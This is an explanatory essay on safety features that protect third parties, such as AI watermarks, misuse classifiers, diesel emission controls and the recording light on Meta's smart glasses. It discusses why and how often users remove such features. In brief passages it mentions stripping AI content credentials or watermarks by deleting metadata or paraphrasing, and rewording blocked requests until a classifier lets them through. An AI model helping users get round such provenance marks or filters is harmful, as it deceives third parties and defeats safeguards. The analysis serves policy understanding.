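# Safety features that protect third parties rather than the user

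## Whom these features protect, and how users escape them

A third-party protection is a safety feature that mainly benefits people other than the product's user or operator. The user is whoever gives the product its instructions, or wears, drives or holds it. The operator is a business that builds its own product on another company's AI model, such as a bank that rents a model to run its customer-service chat. The provider is the company that makes the model or device and decides which features it ships with. In AI products, the main third-party protections are marks that identify AI-generated content, programs that block harmful requests, and systems that report users to the authorities. All of them can leave the user worse off in some way, and the user is often well placed to remove them.

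Most familiar safety features protect the user. A seat belt protects the person wearing it, and an AI coding assistant that asks before deleting a folder protects the folder's owner. People do switch such features off, but they then bear the risk themselves, which gives them some reason to leave the features on. A diesel exhaust filter, by contrast, protects whoever breathes the air behind the truck. The driver pays for the filter and its upkeep but gets no more of the cleaner air than anyone else on the road.

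Safety features can be sorted by who benefits and who is worse off, which depends on how a feature is used as well as on the technology. A watermark is a mark carried in the content itself, and in text it is a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words. If a provider watermarks everything its chatbot writes so that teachers can spot it, the teachers benefit and the student is worse off. But *Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also describes a user who has a model paraphrase a confidential report and embed a hidden mark in the result, so that the user can trace a leak. In that case, much the same technique benefits the user, who requested it.

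### The three kinds in AI products

A provenance mark is any sign, visible or machine-readable, that AI made or altered a piece of content. One example is the small logo in the corner of a picture from Google's Gemini app. The picture also carries Google's invisible SynthID watermark and a content credential, which is cryptographically signed metadata that records how the file was made and follows an industry standard called C2PA. These marks benefit strangers who come across the picture later and want to know what it is.

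A misuse classifier is a program that reads requests or outputs and blocks or flags those likely to harm others. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the classifier blocks the answer. This protects the people who might have breathed the agent, but it denies an answer to the person who asked, and also to a toxicologist whose legitimate question looks too similar.

A reporting hook passes evidence about a user to an authority or other outside body. If a user describes a plan to attack a school and the provider sends the conversation to the police, the report helps protect the pupils, while the user may go to prison.

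In economics, an externality is an effect that a decision has on people who had no part in it and that the product's price does not reflect. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives pollution as the standard example, since a factory counts its own costs but ignores those of the household near the smokestack. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax such harm. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the affected parties might strike a bargain instead, which requires clear property rights, low negotiation costs and good information on both sides. Those conditions seem very unlikely to be met here, because the people whom an unmarked fake will deceive do not know this in advance and so cannot pay its maker to leave the mark on.

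Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI companies may also have too little reason to invest in preventing harms, because many potential harms fall on third parties. For example, the price of a product doesn't reflect the harm to victims of non-consensual intimate imagery. They add that a cautious company risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

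Giving users control does not solve this. *Delegation Rights* (2026) formalizes the point for AI agents that operate a user's accounts. An investment i in the agent affects both the value V it produces and the expected cost of risk K, so society's marginal return is ∂V/∂i − K′(i). The agent's side takes only a fraction of K′(i) into account. User control strengthens the incentive to make the agent productive, but the incentive to reduce third-party risk generally remains too weak unless transfers, liability rules or certification correct it.

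### Four ways to lose a protection

The most obvious way users escape these features is by removing them. Owners of diesel pickups strip out emission controls, and some wearers of smart glasses disable the light that tells bystanders the camera is on. Removal can be much easier with AI content. As Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, a user can delete a content credential from a file's metadata before posting the file. Removing a text watermark takes somewhat more work, typically paraphrasing or translating the text.

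Switching means moving to a rival product that lacks the protection. Liu and colleagues consider this a central obstacle to text watermarks because users who dislike or fear the label can go to another provider or run an open model on their own computer. The provider that adds the mark then loses customers, and the public gains little, because the text that most needed a mark now comes from somewhere else. In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in terms of cost, since the company that pays to embed the mark may not be the one that benefits from checking it.

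An operator can also leave the protection out. The provider may offer a classifier or a marking tool with its model, but the business that builds an app on the model can decline to connect it, and the person using the app may never know there was a choice. Operators may still have reason to want safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) sets out an economic model in which operators bear safety-related costs and therefore want safer AI models, and the provider invests in safety because it can charge them more for access. Competition between operators generally raises that investment. The result assumes no disruption, which is a strong assumption for AI. More importantly, the incentive depends on costs that reach the operator. A bank is hurt when its chatbot insults customers, but an operator probably bears no cost when a picture made in its app deceives a stranger on another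 platform weeks later.

Finally, the provider can drop the protection to keep its customers happy, or never release it, as happened with OpenAI's text watermark. When Google launched its image model Nano Banana Pro, it removed the visible watermark for subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, who often used the pictures professionally, and kept it for everyone else, 9to5Google reported. By July 2026 Android Authority's *Google might soon let you skip the Gemini watermark* (2026) was calling removal a "highly-requested feature". On August 14 Google announced a setting that lets users turn the visible mark off (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Google's Josh Woodward announced it with the words "Papercut fixed", according to Thurrott, and said the mark would stay in countries whose law requires it.

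SynthID and the C2PA metadata remain in the file whatever the user chooses, as Android Authority noted. Google gave up the mark that users could see and complain about, and kept the two that most of them never notice. That is a sensible commercial compromise. But while the logo was a minor annoyance to users, it was the only one of the three marks that other people could read without a tool.

### When removal pays

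Economists who study law enforcement have a simple way to predict when people will break a rule. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace it to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and to an influential article by Gary Becker in 1968. Someone who commits a harmful act obtains a gain and runs a risk of punishment. If that person cares only about the average outcome (economists say "risk-neutral"), the act is worth it when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Removing a safety feature also takes some effort, which adds a term. The user removes the feature when

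g > c + pF

where g is what the user gains from removal, c is the cost in money and effort, p is the chance that someone catches the user, and F is the penalty.

In an invented example, users' gains from removing a safety feature are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Removal takes effort worth 5, the authorities catch one remover in ten, and the penalty is 100. Then c + pF is 5 + 10 = 15, and the 85% of users who gain more than 15 remove the feature. The table varies these numbers. Its last row adds a tamper lockout, which disables a function the user wants if the user disables the protection. In this example, that function is worth 200.

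| Invented setting | Effort c | Expected penalty pF | Function lost | Share who remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy removal, weak enforcement | 5 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0 | 85% |
| Easy removal, strong enforcement | 5 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0 | 35% |
| Hard removal, weak enforcement | 55 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0 | 35% |
| Tamper lockout | 5 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 200 | 0% |

Engineers can reach the same 35% by raising c as police can by raising pF, since only the sum of the two matters. The lockout does better than either because the loss it imposes exceeds the largest gain any user has. That loss is also certain, because the function stops working whether or not anybody is watching, so every user would comply even if c and p were both zero.

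Penalties are a weaker tool when detection is rare. For the expected fine to equal the harm h, the fine must be h/p, where p is the probability of being caught. Polinsky and Shavell credit this formula essentially to Bentham. If removal does harm worth 50 and the authorities catch one remover in ten, the fine must be 500. Victims cannot easily enforce the rules themselves, because private lawsuits work when victims know who injured them, and someone fooled by an unmarked picture seldom knows who removed the mark.

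False accusations weaken the penalty's deterrent effect further. A student who may face a charge of cheating whether or not the essay came from a chatbot has less to lose by cheating. In Polinsky and Shavell's account, mistaken acquittals and mistaken convictions both shrink the gap between the expected penalties for breaking the rule and for keeping it. If p in the strong-enforcement row is the chance that an investigator looks at a user at all, and investigators then clear 20% of the guilty and condemn 10% of the innocent, the gap falls from 60 to 42, and the share of users who remove the feature rises from 35% to 53%.

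Users can also escape a feature by switching to a competitor's product. Switching usually carries no penalty, because using a product that never had the feature breaks no rule, so the user compares g with the trouble of switching. Suppose a rival offers everything the locked product does except the protection, and the trouble of switching is 20. Then 80% of users leave, with or without a lockout. Even a design that nobody can defeat protects very few people if switching is easy.

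### Why real rates are lower

Assuming that gains are spread evenly simplifies the arithmetic but describes users poorly. Most people who make a birthday card with an image generator are not trying to deceive anyone, so an invisible mark does them no harm. If 80% of users gain nothing from removing the mark and the gains of the other 20% are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the share of users who remove it in the first row of the table falls from 85% to 17%. If half of those would-be removers do not know that removal is possible, the share falls to 8.5%.

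Beliefs matter in the same way for penalties. Polinsky and Shavell stress that deterrence depends on the perceived chance of a sanction, and extra enforcement may take time to change that perception. Social norms also restrain some people, through guilt and the disapproval of others. When someone could strip an invisible mark alone at a desk, guilt is probably the main social restraint, since nobody is there to disapprove.

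The gain g also depends on what other people do with the protection. Susser and colleagues argue that creators on a social media platform will try to evade watermarks if the platform uses them to identify and punish individuals, but that no individual creator has a reason to do so if the platform only measures how much of its content is synthetic overall. This is a conjecture about incentives, without data on behaviour, but it fits the rule that an equally removable mark should survive more often when it has smaller consequences for the creator.

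A low removal rate is not reassuring by itself, because the users with the most to gain from removing a mark probably include fraudsters, who need to keep their victims unaware. A mark that stays on 95% of pictures could still be missing from most of the harmful ones.

### Why removal rates are hard to measure

The removal rate is the percentage of originally protected products or outputs that no longer have their protection. It can in principle be measured for diesel pickups, because an inspector knows what the factory installed and can see whether it is still there. With AI content, an inspector may not know whether there was ever a mark to remove. Susser and colleagues point out that any watermarking system misses both content from providers who never marked it and content whose mark someone has removed. The two look the same from outside. Suppose a platform somehow identifies 1,000 AI-generated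 pictures and finds no mark on 600 of them. The removal rate is 60% if users stripped the marks from all 600, but zero if all 600 came from models that add no marks, because the 400 pictures that started with a mark still have it.

Providers could supply part of the denominator. According to daily.dev, Google has put SynthID into more than 100 billion images and videos, and the checking tool in the Gemini app has been used 50 million times. The first figure doesn't show how many of the watermarks survive. The checks aren't a representative sample, since people tend to check pictures they already suspect.

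Even counting the surviving watermarks is difficult. Phan and colleagues consider a case where one document in a thousand carries a watermark, and the detector finds 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million documents, the detector would make about 900 correct detections and 999 false ones, so fewer than half of the flagged documents would have the watermark. A statistician can correct the total if the error rates are known exactly, but they vary with the language, subject and length of the text. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.15% instead of the assumed 0.1%, the corrected estimate of surviving watermarks would be more than 50% too high.

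Evasion of classifiers and reporting hooks is also hard to measure. A provider can count the requests its classifier blocked, but not the harmful ones that a user reworded until they got through. Removal rates omit users who switch providers. If 300 of a provider's 1,000 users move to a rival that doesn't use marks and the other 700 keep their marks, the provider can truthfully report a removal rate of zero.

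## Emission controls on diesel pickup trucks

Diesel pickups make a useful comparison with AI products because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has estimated how many of the trucks have lost emission controls. A modern diesel pickup has a filter that traps soot, a system that feeds some exhaust back into the engine so that less nitrogen oxide forms, and catalysts that clean up much of the rest. *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a study by the EPA's Air Enforcement Division, reports that such a truck emits about 0.2 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. About 50 times as much was standard in the 1980s.

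Emission controls on diesel pickups benefit people who live near the road or downwind of it. The Mid-Atlantic Regional Air Management Association (MARAMA), a coalition of ten air pollution agencies, explains in its *Whitepaper on Tampering and After Market Defeat Devices* (2020) that nitrogen oxides help form ground-level ozone, which causes respiratory problems and some early deaths, and that fine particles do similar harm.

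Owners who remove the controls save the money and time that upkeep takes, and some get more power or better fuel economy. Reichley (2026) reports in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* that one business charged up to $4,500 a truck to disable the software that monitors the controls, so its customers presumably expected to gain more than that. But MARAMA warns that removal shortens the engine's life and lowers the truck's resale value, though its source is an EPA publication from 1993.

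### How EPA counted the trucks

EPA estimated the number of altered trucks from sales of removal products. Its investigators had collected sales records from 26 companies over about five years of civil cases, covering products sold from 2009 through 2019. The study includes only large pickups, with a maximum loaded weight of 8,500 to 14,000 pounds, and only products that completely remove or disable the emission hardware. As far as EPA knew, manufacturers locked each product to one truck at a time, so the analysts counted every sale as one truck.

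For 18 product lines, the manufacturers reported their sales. For another 27, the analysts had records only from distributors, which had handled an unknown share of the total. They assumed these records covered 25%, 50% or 75% of a product's sales, depending on how many other sellers offered it, and scaled up the reported sales to match. If a distributor reported 300 sales and the assumed share was 75%, the product added 400 trucks to the estimate.

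The records alone gave 352,109 trucks, and scaling up raised this to 557,478, so more than a third of the published figure comes from the assumed percentages. About 3.8 million diesel pickups of this size from model year 2003 or later were on the road in 2016 (older ones probably never had these controls). Dividing the scaled-up count by that number gives the study's estimate that 15% of the trucks originally certified with emission controls had lost them. The confirmed sales alone would give 9%.

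In EPA's tests, diesel pickups without emission controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxides as intact ones. The study estimates that the 557,478 stripped trucks will emit 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides over the rest of their lives. That equals the pollution from more than 9 million additional intact pickups, over twice the number originally fitted with controls. Trucks with the most advanced catalysts, sold since 2010, make up 37% of the stripped trucks but account for 58% of the excess, partly because they were so clean when intact.

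About half of the removals happened by the time the truck was three years old, and over 85% by age eight, so many owners were probably not avoiding a repair bill on a worn-out truck. The ages are rough because the analysts estimated them from average model years.

The state figures rest on less evidence. EPA had more than 150,000 usable invoices from 18 cases, and it divided the national total according to each state's share of them. North Dakota has the highest share of stripped trucks, at 25.6% of diesel pickups from 2003 or later, followed by Idaho at 24.4%. Texas has the most stripped trucks, about 65,000, but they are only 11.9% of its fleet. California has the lowest share, 2.7%. A state's figure will be too low if these sellers happened to have few customers there.

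### Which way the estimate errs

EPA says explicitly that this is not an estimate of national prevalence. Its investigators see only the companies they investigate, and some other companies work secretively and keep sales out of their records. People also tamper with vehicles the study leaves out, such as motorcycles and farm equipment. One host of an EPA (2023) podcast said that "no one really knows" how widespread the problem is.

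The estimated number of trucks is more likely to be too low than too high. It leaves out 12 other product lines that EPA knew of but had no sales data for, and it excludes partial tampering, which EPA calls common. However, it may include products that buyers never used or second purchases for the same truck, and EPA may have scaled the number up too much.

The 15% is harder to judge because it compares eleven years of sales with the trucks registered in a single year. Some stripped trucks had been scrapped before 2016, and the 3.8 million excludes trucks built after that year. Both make the percentage too high. If 4.5 million different trucks had been on the road at some point in the period, the same sales would give 12%. The true share could still be above or below 15%.

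EPA staff have since begun to check vehicles directly. Fulper, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Efforts to Identify and Quantify the Prevalence and Emissions Impact*, describe tests of all 67 medium- and heavy-duty vehicles at a Colorado auction in July 2024. Three, or 4.5%, had possibly been tampered with. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 12%. Colorado also forbids the sale of tampered vehicles, so they may be underrepresented at an auction. Checks in New Jersey that year flagged 14 of 93 vehicles, or 15%. The samples are not limited to pickups, so they can't confirm the 2020 estimate, but they make it look plausible.

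### Going after the sellers

The Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, forbids anyone to knowingly remove or disable a vehicle's emission controls. It also forbids making, selling, offering to sell or installing a part whose main effect is to defeat them, if the person knows or should know that this is its purpose. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty was $4,819 for an individual who tampered with a truck, $48,192 for a manufacturer or dealer who did so, and $4,819 for each illegal device. Makers of tools that strip AI watermarks mostly face no similar rule.

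Federal enforcement concentrates on sellers and installers, where a single case can affect many trucks. According to *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026), Aaron Rudolf of North Carolina was connected to the sale or installation of more than 250,000 devices between 2014 and 2019. To reach as many trucks through their owners, EPA would have to find them one at a time, with little information to guide it. Sellers lock their products to individual trucks, so each new owner who wants one generally has to buy one, and closing a large seller makes removing emission controls more expensive or difficult for all of them.

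EPA made these devices a national enforcement priority for fiscal years 2020 to 2023. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* page lists 172 finalized civil cases, with $55.5 million in penalties, and 17 completed criminal cases, with $5.6 million in penalties and a combined 54 months of incarceration. Inspectors from 26 states and the District of Columbia attended the agency's training. These figures don't show whether fewer owners removed emission controls from their trucks.

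Some of the fines totaled millions of dollars, but they were small relative to sales. Rudolf and his company faced $7 million in civil penalties and $3 million in criminal fines, or about $40 per device. Matt Geouge, also of North Carolina, sold over 14,000 devices and kept selling after EPA warned him in 2015. His civil penalty was $1.3 million, or about $93 per device. The business that charged up to $4,500 a truck brought in $4.3 million over two years, and its owner was fined $25,000. Sellers could reasonably treat such fines as a cost of doing business, but they could not treat prison that way. Courts sentenced Geouge to a year in prison and the owner of that business to four months.

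Guillén reports that many of the people convicted say they were helping truck owners who could not afford to repair their emission systems. Some may well have been, but people other than the owners also breathed the exhaust from those trucks.

### Whether inspection helps

EPA leaves most efforts to reduce demand for removing emission controls to the states, whose obvious tool is the periodic emissions inspection. Removal is much less appealing if a truck stripped of its controls fails inspection and the owner has to restore them. Green Car Reports' *Illegal emissions tampering on diesel trucks is rampant* linked low removal rates in some states to routine inspection, and the Mid-Atlantic figures are weak evidence for the same link. West Virginia, the only state in MARAMA's coalition without an inspection program, has the coalition's highest share of stripped trucks, at 20.2%.

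However, this comparison does not control for other differences between states. Virginia and New Jersey both inspect vehicles, but their shares (16.4% and 9.1%) differ by more than those of Virginia and West Virginia. New Jersey also fines dealers and repair shops and regularly sends them warnings about tampering. California, where the share is 2.7%, has pursued dealers and body shops too. An inspection program may cover only part of a state, and rural states may have more owners who want a truck without emission controls. The state figures are therefore consistent with inspection having a large effect or almost none.

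Officials interviewed by MARAMA gave several reasons why inspection might fail. Staff at some testing stations are friendly with local customers and may be reluctant to report them. The penalties may be too low to deter anyone, and politicians in many of the states resist expanding the programs. Detecting tampering seems to be easier. In an earlier trial on about 75 vehicles, Fulper and colleagues found that commercial tools designed to check a vehicle in under two or three minutes identified tampering with a 94% success rate.

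Public complaints are a weak means of enforcement. North Carolina's website for reporting smoking trucks received 20 complaints in 2019, while EPA estimates that about 13,800 pickups in the state have had their emission controls removed. The agency that receives the complaints can only send the owner a letter, because only the motor vehicle division can issue fines. In Virginia, a police officer must personally see the smoke before issuing a citation.

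### The retreat from enforcement in 2025 and 2026

EPA began its campaign against devices that defeat emission controls during Donald Trump's first term as president, but the federal government has abandoned criminal enforcement in his second. Prosecutors were still obtaining indictments in 2025, but that November Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that on January 21, 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over the sale of the devices and to bring no new ones. The order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and over 20 investigations. EPA's enforcement chief also told staff to stop criminal work on tampering with emission software.

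The legal argument for this came from lawyers for Tracy Coiteux, an autobody shop owner, in her appeal. They argued that the law does not require anyone to maintain a truck's diagnostic software, so tampering with it can only be a civil offense. EPA's career lawyers disagreed in an internal memo that CBS News reviewed, pointing out that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use and not only when they left the factory. The appeals court had not ruled when Blanche adopted the defense's conclusion.

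People who had already been convicted then received relief. In March a court ended the probation of Rudolf's company, Rudy's Performance Parts, and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented it. The government did not oppose the request. In July Trump pardoned Rudolf, Geouge and seven others. He announced two more pardons in October while campaigning in Alaska, and on December 3 the White House said he had pardoned nine people for Clean Air Act violations, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs 63 pardons and commutations* (2026). Coiteux was among the nine, according to ABC News' *Trump grants pardons, commutations to 63 individuals* (2026).

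The ban on defeat devices still stands, and Guillén (2026) notes in *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'* that civil enforcement may continue. Civil cases produced about ten times as much in penalties as criminal ones during the 2020–2023 initiative. But sellers no longer have to consider the risk of federal prison. Will Humble of the Arizona Public Health Association told Reichley that the change is discretionary and that the next president could reverse it.

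EPA has also proposed to weaken a protection built into the trucks. Many diesel engines need a fluid that lets the catalyst break down nitrogen oxides, and they lose power if the tank runs dry, which works as a tamper lockout. In July 2026, EPA proposed to end these power cuts (Wolfe, 2026, *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*). The final rule was still pending in mid-November (Clark, 2026, *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*).

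Eight environmental groups objected in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026). They call the power cuts the main mechanism that keeps drivers in compliance, and estimate that if only 2% of heavy-duty vehicles ran without diesel exhaust fluid, the extra nitrogen oxides would reach 2.4 to 4.3 million tons by 2055. These are opponents' figures, and the 2% is an assumption. One argument against the power cuts is that a faulty sensor can trigger one, which punishes a driver who has done nothing wrong and creates a reason to strip out the whole system. Still, the groups are probably right that emissions would rise without the power cuts, because drivers could save money by not refilling the fluid tank. They wouldn't need to buy an illegal device to do this, so enforcement against sellers couldn't prevent it.

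## The recording light on Meta's smart glasses

Meta's smart glasses look much like ordinary glasses but have a camera in the frame. A small white light on the front blinks briefly when the wearer takes a photo and keeps blinking throughout a video. The light has no off switch, and Meta (2026) says it is meant to tell people nearby when the wearer is recording.

Only bystanders benefit directly from the light, because the wearer already knows the camera is on. A bystander who sees the light can object or walk away, which some wearers want to avoid. Phones have no such light, but Sataua (2026) notes in *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* that a phone pointed at a stranger is hard to miss.

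Wearers as a group benefit if the light makes other people more comfortable with the glasses. *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* (Kuo, 2026) reports that in July 2026 New York's courts stopped letting people wear camera glasses in over 1,240 buildings. Every such ban makes the glasses less useful. But a single wearer who disables the light has almost no effect on public trust. Meta sells millions of pairs, so it has a much stronger reason than any single wearer to keep the light working. Its reason is probably also stronger than Google's reason to keep a visible logo on its pictures.

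### How visible the light is

The light on Meta's first model, Ray-Ban Stories (2021), measured 0.9 millimeters. On the next model, Ray-Ban Meta (2023), it measures 2 millimeters, which gives it almost five times the area if both lights are round. The 2023 model was also the first with a tamper lockout, a sensor that stops the camera from recording if something covers the light. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) lists this sensor and a more noticeable blinking pattern among the changes to that model.

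Hamburg's data protection authority took apart a 2023 pair of Meta's glasses and published a 53-page report in September 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), its investigators found that the light on that model alternates between dim and bright during a video. On the later Gen 2 glasses, the light goes fully dark between flashes, which makes it somewhat easier to notice. They found the light essentially invisible on both models outdoors or in direct sunlight. Meta says it tested the brightness to make sure people could see the light in the daytime. The authority's finding probably deserves more weight, since Meta sells the glasses.

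If few people can see the light outdoors, a wearer secretly filming there gains little by disabling it. A low removal rate could therefore partly reflect how poorly the light protects bystanders.

On the Gen 2 glasses, the light also stays off when the wearer asks Meta's AI about something in view, although the AI uses the camera to answer. Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked for long periods, and says it protects bystanders in other ways, such as removing identifying information. People probably would get used to the blinking, but bystanders can no longer assume that the camera is off when the light is off.

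### From a $60 service to a national market

In October 2025, 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* reported that Bong Kim, a hobbyist, disabled the light for a fee. The altered glasses looked new and kept all their functions. The lockout failed because it detected only a covered light, and Kim disabled the light itself.

By June 2026, people in at least 30 states were offering to hide the glasses' recording light for as much as $100. The technology journalist Joanna Stern found these offers on Facebook Marketplace, which Meta owns, according to Slashdot's summary of her investigation, *Black Market Tinkerers on Facebook Marketplace Offer to Hide 'Recording Lights'*. She counted 23 listings in the New York and New Jersey area. A man who altered a pair while she watched said eight more customers had contacted him that day.

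Some owners told Stern that they didn't want people asking questions while they recorded. One journalist wanted to film federal immigration agents without becoming a target. Others have worse reasons. *SB 1130* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on recording lights, cites reports of men who secretly film women in public and post the videos, some of which have gone viral and led to online harassment.

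Meta told Stern that it had removed thousands of ads and Marketplace listings for tampering services. It also bans accounts and takes legal action against sellers, including those who operate outside its platforms. But many of the listings Stern found disappeared only after she pointed them out. As with diesel removal products, action against one seller can prevent many removals. However, disabling a light takes much less skill than reprogramming a truck, and the man Stern watched had learned it from online videos.

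### Meta's updates in the summer of 2026

On July 7, 2026, Meta announced that the glasses would also disable the camera if they detected that someone had tampered with or destroyed the light. The update was mandatory and went to the Ray-Ban and Oakley models and the new $300 Meta Glasses, according to Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update*. According to Quartz (2026), the camera is disabled permanently.

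Within weeks, Engadget's *A $2 sticker let me bypass the Meta Glasses' anti-creep feature* showed that the older problem of covered lights remained. The reporter bought cheap covers that hid the light from most people without triggering a warning. Similar products were easy to find on Amazon and elsewhere. The Hamburg investigators also found that some coverings defeated the sensor.

A second gap was that the glasses checked the light only when a recording started, so a wearer could cover it afterwards and keep filming. On August 27 Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables division, announced an update that stops the camera if the light is covered during a recording. Neither Himel's announcement nor Kuo's account of it indicates that the update detects the cheap covers.

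Kuo explains that Meta may have started with a single check because it uses little power, while repeated checks drain a small battery throughout the recording. With repeated checks, a wearer can still film secretly until the next one, so glasses that checked every two seconds, for example, would allow up to two seconds of secret video each time. Meta has not published the interval.

### What the lockout does to the wearer's choice

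A wearer who disables the light usually wants to record secretly, which requires a working camera. Locking the camera when tampering is detected therefore takes away the whole benefit of disabling the light, as well as the camera's ordinary uses. Capelouto (2026), in *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses*, describes the locked glasses as "a pair of expensive Bluetooth headphones".

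The earlier example of a tamper lockout assumed that it always worked. If the glasses detect tampering only with probability p, removal pays when

(1 − p)g > c + pL

where g is what secret recording is worth to the wearer, c is the cost of disabling the light, and L is what the camera is worth for everything else. Rearranging gives p < (g − c)/(g + L). Suppose that g is $300, c is $100 and L is $200. Then removal pays only if p is below 200/500, or 40%, so even a fairly unreliable check would deter this wearer.

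A cover may cost $2, and if the glasses detect it, the wearer can remove it and use the camera again, so L is close to zero. Using the cover is then worthwhile unless the glasses detect more than 99% of attempts. Meta could raise L by permanently disabling the camera whenever something covers the light, but a hat or a stray finger can cover it by accident.

Detecting a cover is difficult because the glasses cannot measure the light from where a bystander stands. They rely on an indirect sign that nothing is blocking the light, and some covers do not change that sign. Kuo compares this with an Apple patent application, published in August 2026, for a device that plays a sound when it records and uses a separate, secure microphone to verify that the sound played. This design would be harder to defeat by altering the software, but it would still check the sound at the device rather than at the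 bystander's ear.

The lockout can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. BGR's *Meta Is Disabling Cameras For Smart Glass Modders* reports that the July update also disables the camera if the light is broken, and Meta's post mentions no exception for accidents. Suppose owners deliberately disable 1,000 lights and accidentally break 2,000. If the check caught every broken light, two-thirds of the cameras it disabled would belong to people who hadn't tampered with them. Losing the camera could be especially serious for blind wearers, who use it to have menus read to them and might not know that the light had broken.

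Meta could introduce these checks after selling the glasses because it controls their firmware, or built-in software. An owner who paid Kim $60 in October 2025 could have a working camera for nine months and then lose it after an update. The EPA has no comparable way to act against a truck stripped of its emissions controls. The prospect of future updates should also deter some owners, since an alteration that works today may leave them without a working camera next year.

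Meta usually updates the check after people have found a way around the previous version. Himel called it "a little bit of a cat and mouse game" and told Capelouto that Meta would probably never be done. Anyone with the glasses can keep testing new ways to defeat the check.

### How many lights people have disabled

The only published removal rate comes from Meta. In September 2026 Himel told Capelouto that people had tampered with less than 0.1% of all glasses sold, and that Meta had disabled the cameras of thousands of users. Meta gave no exact count. Its partner EssilorLuxottica reported sales of more than 7 million pairs in 2025, and 0.1% of 7 million is 7,000.

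Stern's findings are consistent with a number of that size. She estimated that thousands of people were disabling the light. If 100 sellers had each altered one pair a week between late October 2025 and early June 2026, the total would be about 3,200 pairs.

Still, Meta's estimate probably understates how many wearers hide the light. Meta can count only the tampering it detects, and the covers in Engadget's test triggered no warning. If nine wearers used an undetected cover for every one whose tampering Meta detected, the true rate would be up to 1%. Meta has also not explained how it treats older pairs that may lack the sensor, or pairs that nobody uses any more. Accidental breakage could inflate the estimate if Meta counts it as tampering.

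Even if 1% of wearers disabled the light, the rate would be far below EPA's 15% for diesel pickups, probably because most wearers don't want to film anyone secretly. But the few who do disable it may cause much of the harm, as with the few who remove marks from AI pictures.

### Whether owners should be free to disable it

Some people object that owners should be able to alter hardware they have bought. Disabling a light doesn't by itself record anyone, and much filming in public is legal. On this view, the law should punish unlawful recording, not changes to the device. Someone might also have a legitimate reason to record unnoticed, as with the journalist who filmed immigration agents.

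The main reply is that disabling the light matters only because of its effect on other people. The California committee's analysis, quoting an earlier one from the state Senate, calls it a "conscious, premeditated choice to deceive the people around them". It also mentions a client who noticed during a waxing appointment that the technician was wearing Meta glasses. The technician said they weren't recording, but the client couldn't verify this. Laws against secret recording do little for victims who never learn they were recorded, and a working light is one of the few ways they could find out.

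The reply seems stronger against claims of ownership than against the journalist's case, but a device cannot distinguish a journalist from a harasser, and the journalist can use another camera. Even the business groups that opposed California's bill accepted part of the reply. Their coalition, led by the trade association TechNet, argued that the wearer, not the manufacturer, should be liable for unlawful recording. But it did not object in principle to liability for people who make, sell or use technology that disables the light.

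The ownership objection is stronger against Meta's method of enforcement. Meta sold its customers a camera, and now it alone decides whose camera to disable, using a test it has not disclosed. An authorized repair that replaced the light and restored the camera would remove much of the unfairness without weakening the protection for bystanders.

### What the law requires

Meta's terms of service forbid tampering with the light, but Stern reported that tampering itself was not illegal. Recording people without their consent can be illegal, depending on the state. California came close to outlawing tampering with SB 1130, a bill that would have required a prominent recording indicator on wearable devices sold in the state from 2028. Disabling the indicator would have been punishable by up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $1,500.

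Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2026. According to Sataua, Newsom agreed that invasive uses of the technology "demand a legislative response", but thought the bill could cover smartwatches and other everyday devices and that it duplicated existing privacy law. A bill with a narrower definition of a wearable recording device could resolve the first objection. The second is less convincing, because the existing laws he cited punish secret recording but do not require devices to reveal it.

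Louisiana enacted a law in 2026 that requires the wearer to notify people in a direct conversation when recording or transcribing it, with some exceptions. In October, a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill that would require a visible indicator on the glasses.

European regulators doubt that a light is enough. France's data protection authority said in June that such signals have a limited range and "therefore appear insufficient", according to TNW's *Meta’s glasses now stop recording if you cover the LED*. Hamburg's authority concluded that wearers are legally responsible for getting permission from the people they record, and that a dim light doesn't give those people enough information to consent. Wearers could meet that standard by announcing that they are recording, but few are likely to do so every time.

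Because no law requires Meta to include a light, the company can also decide to use it less. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing glasses that would record audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that wearers could later ask the AI about what they had seen or heard. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, relays the report that executives had discussed leaving the light off while these features were running. The plans could still change, and neither Meta nor the wearer would have access to the raw footage. But if the light stayed off, even unaltered glasses would give bystanders no signal that they were being recorded.

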